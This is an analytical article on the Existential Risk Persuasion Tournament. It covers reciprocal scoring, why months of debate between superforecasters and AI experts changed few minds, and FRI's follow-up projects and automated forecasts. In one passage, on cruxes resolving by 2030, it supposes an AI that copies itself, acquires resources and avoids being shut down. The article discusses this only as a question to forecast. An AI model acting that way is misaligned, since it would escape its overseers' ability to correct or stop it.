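Like the Brier score, squared distance works poorly for very small probabilities. Suppose the other group's median is 0.38%, as the superforecasters' was for extinction from AI. Predictions of 0.1% and 0.001% differ by a factor of 100, yet their squared distances from the median are only 0.08 and 0.14. A prediction of 3% has a squared distance of 6.9. Using the rule on raw percentages would heavily penalize guesses that were too high and barely distinguish between those that were too low.

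### Why predicting other people might take work

If the prize depends only on agreement, forecasters could all settle on an easy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. The forecasters win a large prize only if all three give the same answer. Any of the three answers can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone.

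Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the contest does, though not necessarily who. Answering zero or 100 million no longer wins, so Bob and Charlie must do the modelling too. This works only if the prize is worth the effort and everyone believes that careful research will lead them all to the same answer.

The XPT's results cast doubt on that last condition. After months of research and argument, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was still far above the superforecasters'. A participant who expected careful people to disagree could not predict the other group's median just by working out the truth. Asking for separate predictions of superforecasters and experts eased this problem, but it also meant that at least one of the two paid answers would often differ from the participant's own belief.

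### The evidence from short-run questions

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters won the prizes. In the control group, five people won $100 each by lottery. A further 17 superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for prizes based on the real outcomes.

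The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured against the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of the best guess | Error across the full range of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on real outcomes when the researchers compared best guesses, and both beat the control group. It did slightly worse when they counted the full range of percentiles each person gave. Participants under reciprocal scoring spent about as long on the survey as those scored on real outcomes (a median of 44 minutes against 41), so they don't seem to have looked for a low-effort way to win.

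This is good evidence that the method can motivate people on questions about the next few weeks, but weaker evidence about 2100. The superforecasters were the most accurate group in the experiment, so anyone who predicted them well was bound to get close to the truth. For extinction by 2100, nobody knows which group is accurate. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 design paper that reciprocal and objective scores were highly correlated "at least in the short run". The Forecasting Research Institute later found almost no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so a high reciprocal score can't show whose estimate for 2100 is better.

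In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams reached similar conclusions, which the researchers thought held up well in hindsight. The agreement alone proves little, because the forecasters were trying to match each other.

### Shared errors and other objections

The most serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting a mistake that everyone else is making. If the whole group underestimates a risk, a forecaster who sees the error earns more by repeating it. The superforecaster who wrote the account calls this an incentive for groupthink, and adds that people might ignore evidence that is hard to put into words or verify, since others are unlikely to consider it. The superforecaster thought the incentives were weak enough for a sincere wish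 to be accurate to outweigh them, but also that dogmatism might have outweighed them instead.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that choosing the right group solves much of the problem, because a forecaster has little reason to expect people with strong records to be biased. Karger made the same point to Rodriguez and Harris, saying that someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex subject might just say 50%, whereas predicting the views of skilled forecasters or specialists takes thought. This answer is reasonable for elections and oil prices, but for extinction it assumes much of what the tournament was supposed to find out, because neither group had a record on such questions.

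Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an important but obscure article should ignore it when predicting the forecasts of a group that hasn't. The designers' solution is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The XPT's specialist groups were much smaller, and for its 12 nuclear experts the chance would be 28%. Even if one of them found the article, it would affect the group's median only if that person convinced enough of the others.

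Cheating is easier to prevent. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance and skip the research. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussion and using more than two teams. According to the superforecaster, the XPT calculated each forecaster's target median without the people that forecaster had interacted with, which would have made such a deal harder.

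In the 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues called measures of this kind a "silver standard" and advised treating them warily unless they reduced noise or bias or helped predict real outcomes. FRI's report therefore relies mainly on the unpaid beliefs for its long-run risk estimates. The paid predictions instead show how well participants understood one another. For instance, the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

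## Why months of argument changed few minds

The tournament's designers expected argument to lead participants to similar probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Morris later acknowledged that this did not happen on the questions where participants had disagreed most, such as extinction from AI by 2100. According to FRI's announcement of the results, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite cash prizes for persuading others.

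### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives each group's final median forecasts for 2100. In the rows on AI, the experts are the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

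In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, but the specialists' estimate is about seven times the superforecasters', a ratio nearly as large as the one for AI.

The choice of measure also affects how much the arguments seem to have achieved. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the first stage, when everyone forecast privately, the median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

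The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts. They finished close to 3.25%, the midpoint between the two groups' original forecasts. The superforecasters' median also fell, moving slightly further from the experts' original view. Persuasion might explain the experts' shift, but Karger suggested that news of growing attention to AI safety during the tournament could also have reassured them.

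Karger also saw disagreement narrow somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes. The change on AI was statistically significant at the 5% level if every forecast is treated as independent, but their independence is doubtful because the forecasters had spent months reading their teammates' arguments. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, and those who left might have changed their minds had they stayed, although Karger suspected that most would not have.

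### Fading effort and careless answers

Several participants later shared their recollections of the tournament online, though most had seen only their own team. One, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and FRI no longer required people to post in the forum, but thought other causes mattered more.

Another participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. The team felt to this participant like a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and they thought a group of three to five would have been more engaging.

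One superforecaster wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. FRI had asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. The superforecaster would have preferred to argue about a few central issues, such as when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass human abilities. Karger now also thinks FRI asked too many questions.

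Some participants complained about low participation and poor answers. One said only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone else had apparently forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. But recollections conflict, and one participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

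Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent. Others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He could not say how common each kind was. A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, but they could easily have made persuasion harder, because people have little reason to defer to a group whose members make obvious mistakes.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, which suggests that low effort was not the main reason for the stalemate. This evidence is imperfect because people with strong opinions may also post the most. Karger replied that critics can always say participants should have spent longer on a subject, and that the XPT had already obtained more engagement than other studies of these risks.

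### Comment threads and team loyalty

Damien Laird, another participant, recalled many conversations that had changed people's minds, but was not sure any had taken place in a written comment thread. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up calls to examine assumptions and disagreements, though he recognised that calls would have been harder to organise and analyse.

Karger accepted part of this criticism. FRI had not scheduled video calls or given anyone the job of noticing when two people were stuck. He described an exchange in which an expert relied on Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. They argued back and forth without making progress. In other threads, participants revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

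Even a successful exchange might settle only a small part of a disagreement. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes an exchange between its author and a teammate who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. The author recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. But the teammate probably had similar doubts that they never discussed. Many superforecasters also suspected that recent progress in AI was hype like that which had led to disappointment before, and the author found no way to get them to look more closely.

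The teams may have made people stubborn. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged a tribal attitude, which is plausible because superforecasters and experts spent the second stage apart. Teammates could also see each other's forecasts from then on, so anyone who changed their mind did so in front of others. However, the two groups' medians for extinction from AI already differed by a factor of 12 in the private first stage, so team loyalty can't have created that gap, though it may have helped preserve it. FRI had no teams that were mixed from the start, so it could not measure the effect.

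### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues proposed a psychological explanation. They argued that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who adjust their probabilities methodically as each piece of evidence comes in, but less so if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. A forecaster who looks for confirming evidence risks an embarrassing score on a question about next year, but there is almost no such risk on a question about 2100.

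Two results fit this explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the short run. They also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other participants would forecast.

The first result could also arise without any bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive decades from now has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger similarly told Rodriguez and Harris that participants agreed on short-run questions because a flat line and the start of an exponential curve look much alike. The second result is better evidence of a mistake, because FRI could compare the predictions with what the other participants had forecast. But people can misjudge how many others agree with them and still be right about the risk. Neither result explains why the superforecasters were so hard to persuade.

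The arguments about AI may also have addressed only a small part of what divided people. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to do the same for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks people may differ in how fragile they believe the world is, and a debate about AI would do little to change that. But the correlation could also come from beliefs about AI itself. Someone who expects advanced AI soon, and thinks it would make bioweapons easier to build or nuclear war more likely, should raise all three estimates.

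### People who predicted others well

Participants who predicted other participants' forecasts well (high "intersubjective accuracy") gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For example, superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

One interpretation is that people who understand others' views have considered more of the arguments, and that doing so leads to lower estimates. FRI reported some evidence that people who predict others' views well are also more accurate on short-run questions. But when it later scored the short-run forecasts, it found that accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, so skill at predicting others' views is only weak evidence of skill at predicting outcomes by 2100.

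The scoring method may also have favoured low forecasters. Imagine two people who both assume that everyone agrees with them about extinction from AI. One believes the risk is 0.1% and the other believes it is 20%. Their squared errors in predicting the final medians of 0.38% and 3% would be:

- for the person at 0.1%, 0.28² + 2.9² ≈ 8.5
- for the person at 20%, 19.62² + 17² ≈ 674

Neither forecaster has shown any understanding of other people, but the low forecaster's error is about 80 times smaller. A scoring rule based on ratios would make the difference much smaller. The finding shows that low forecasts went with good predictions of the group, but it doesn't by itself show that the low forecasts were closer to the truth.

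### A smaller and more structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested several of these explanations in a follow-up project on AI risk, which it ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics had given very low forecasts in the XPT. FRI found the concerned participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community. It did this partly in response to complaints that the XPT's experts had not been the best advocates for their side.

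The project lasted eight weeks and covered one subject. Participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls, some of them with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31 hours. After the project ended, FRI and Morris described a format they were still developing, in which each side must show, for example in an "ideological Turing test", that it can state the other's arguments before answering them.

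The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project. More time and live conversation therefore made little difference, which weakens the case that low effort and comment threads explain why few minds changed in the XPT. Those explanations could still hold for the XPT as a whole, because FRI chose the project's participants for their extreme disagreement, and people with moderate views might have been easier to persuade. The project also didn't test the effect of team loyalty, since it assigned everyone to one of two opposing camps.

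FRI concluded that the two sides understood each other fairly well, because each could summarise the other's case. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For the sceptics' numbers to be consistent, their estimate if it did not happen would have to be:

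(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.091%

They would become ten times as worried in the unlikely case but would barely change their views in the likely one. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of its top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points.

The two sides disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This difference helps explain why the two sides were much closer on the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years.

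The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Such arguments are fragile, because if each of five independent steps has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. One reader thought the difference came from the positions each side had to defend, since sceptics can point to the historical record, while anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. Another replied that this did not make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

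After seeing how little people changed their minds, Karger suggested asking whether they agree on what to do. The XPT had already found some sign of agreement. When FRI asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Better questions

The XPT's early indicators had mostly failed to separate worried forecasters from unworried ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better indicators by building conditional trees, diagrams that show how the probability of an outcome would change depending on whether earlier events happen. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 and named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of occurring,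 sometimes on the assumption that an earlier event in the tree had already happened.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about an alarming but very unlikely event gets a low score, as the METR crux did among the sceptics.

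McCaslin and colleagues then compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times more informative. The best of these was whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic freedoms or access to their money, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites, regardless of when that question resolved.

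The new questions were a clear improvement, but even a score of 3.55% leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. Only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, rated the questions. The method is also labour-intensive, since producing the questions took more than 20 interviews and a great deal of writing.

### Repeated and automated forecasts

The XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022, and its long schedule had driven away many experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had learned to survey busy experts instead of asking them to join four months of discussion. FRI surveys experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so they can update their forecasts as events unfold. In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The XPT's AI experts had said 5% and 12%. The two groups contain different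 people and answered slightly different questions, so the lower numbers don't show that anyone changed their mind.

In September 2026, FRI also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes forecasts by four leading AI models. The models do their own research online and make new forecasts every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). They can answer far more questions than people can, which avoids the XPT's problems with workload and dropout. The launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

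The last figure is almost the same as the 12% from the XPT's AI experts, but it is hardly independent support because models that search the web can find the XPT's results. The best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on FRI's benchmark, but nobody knows how accurate either models or people are about 2100.
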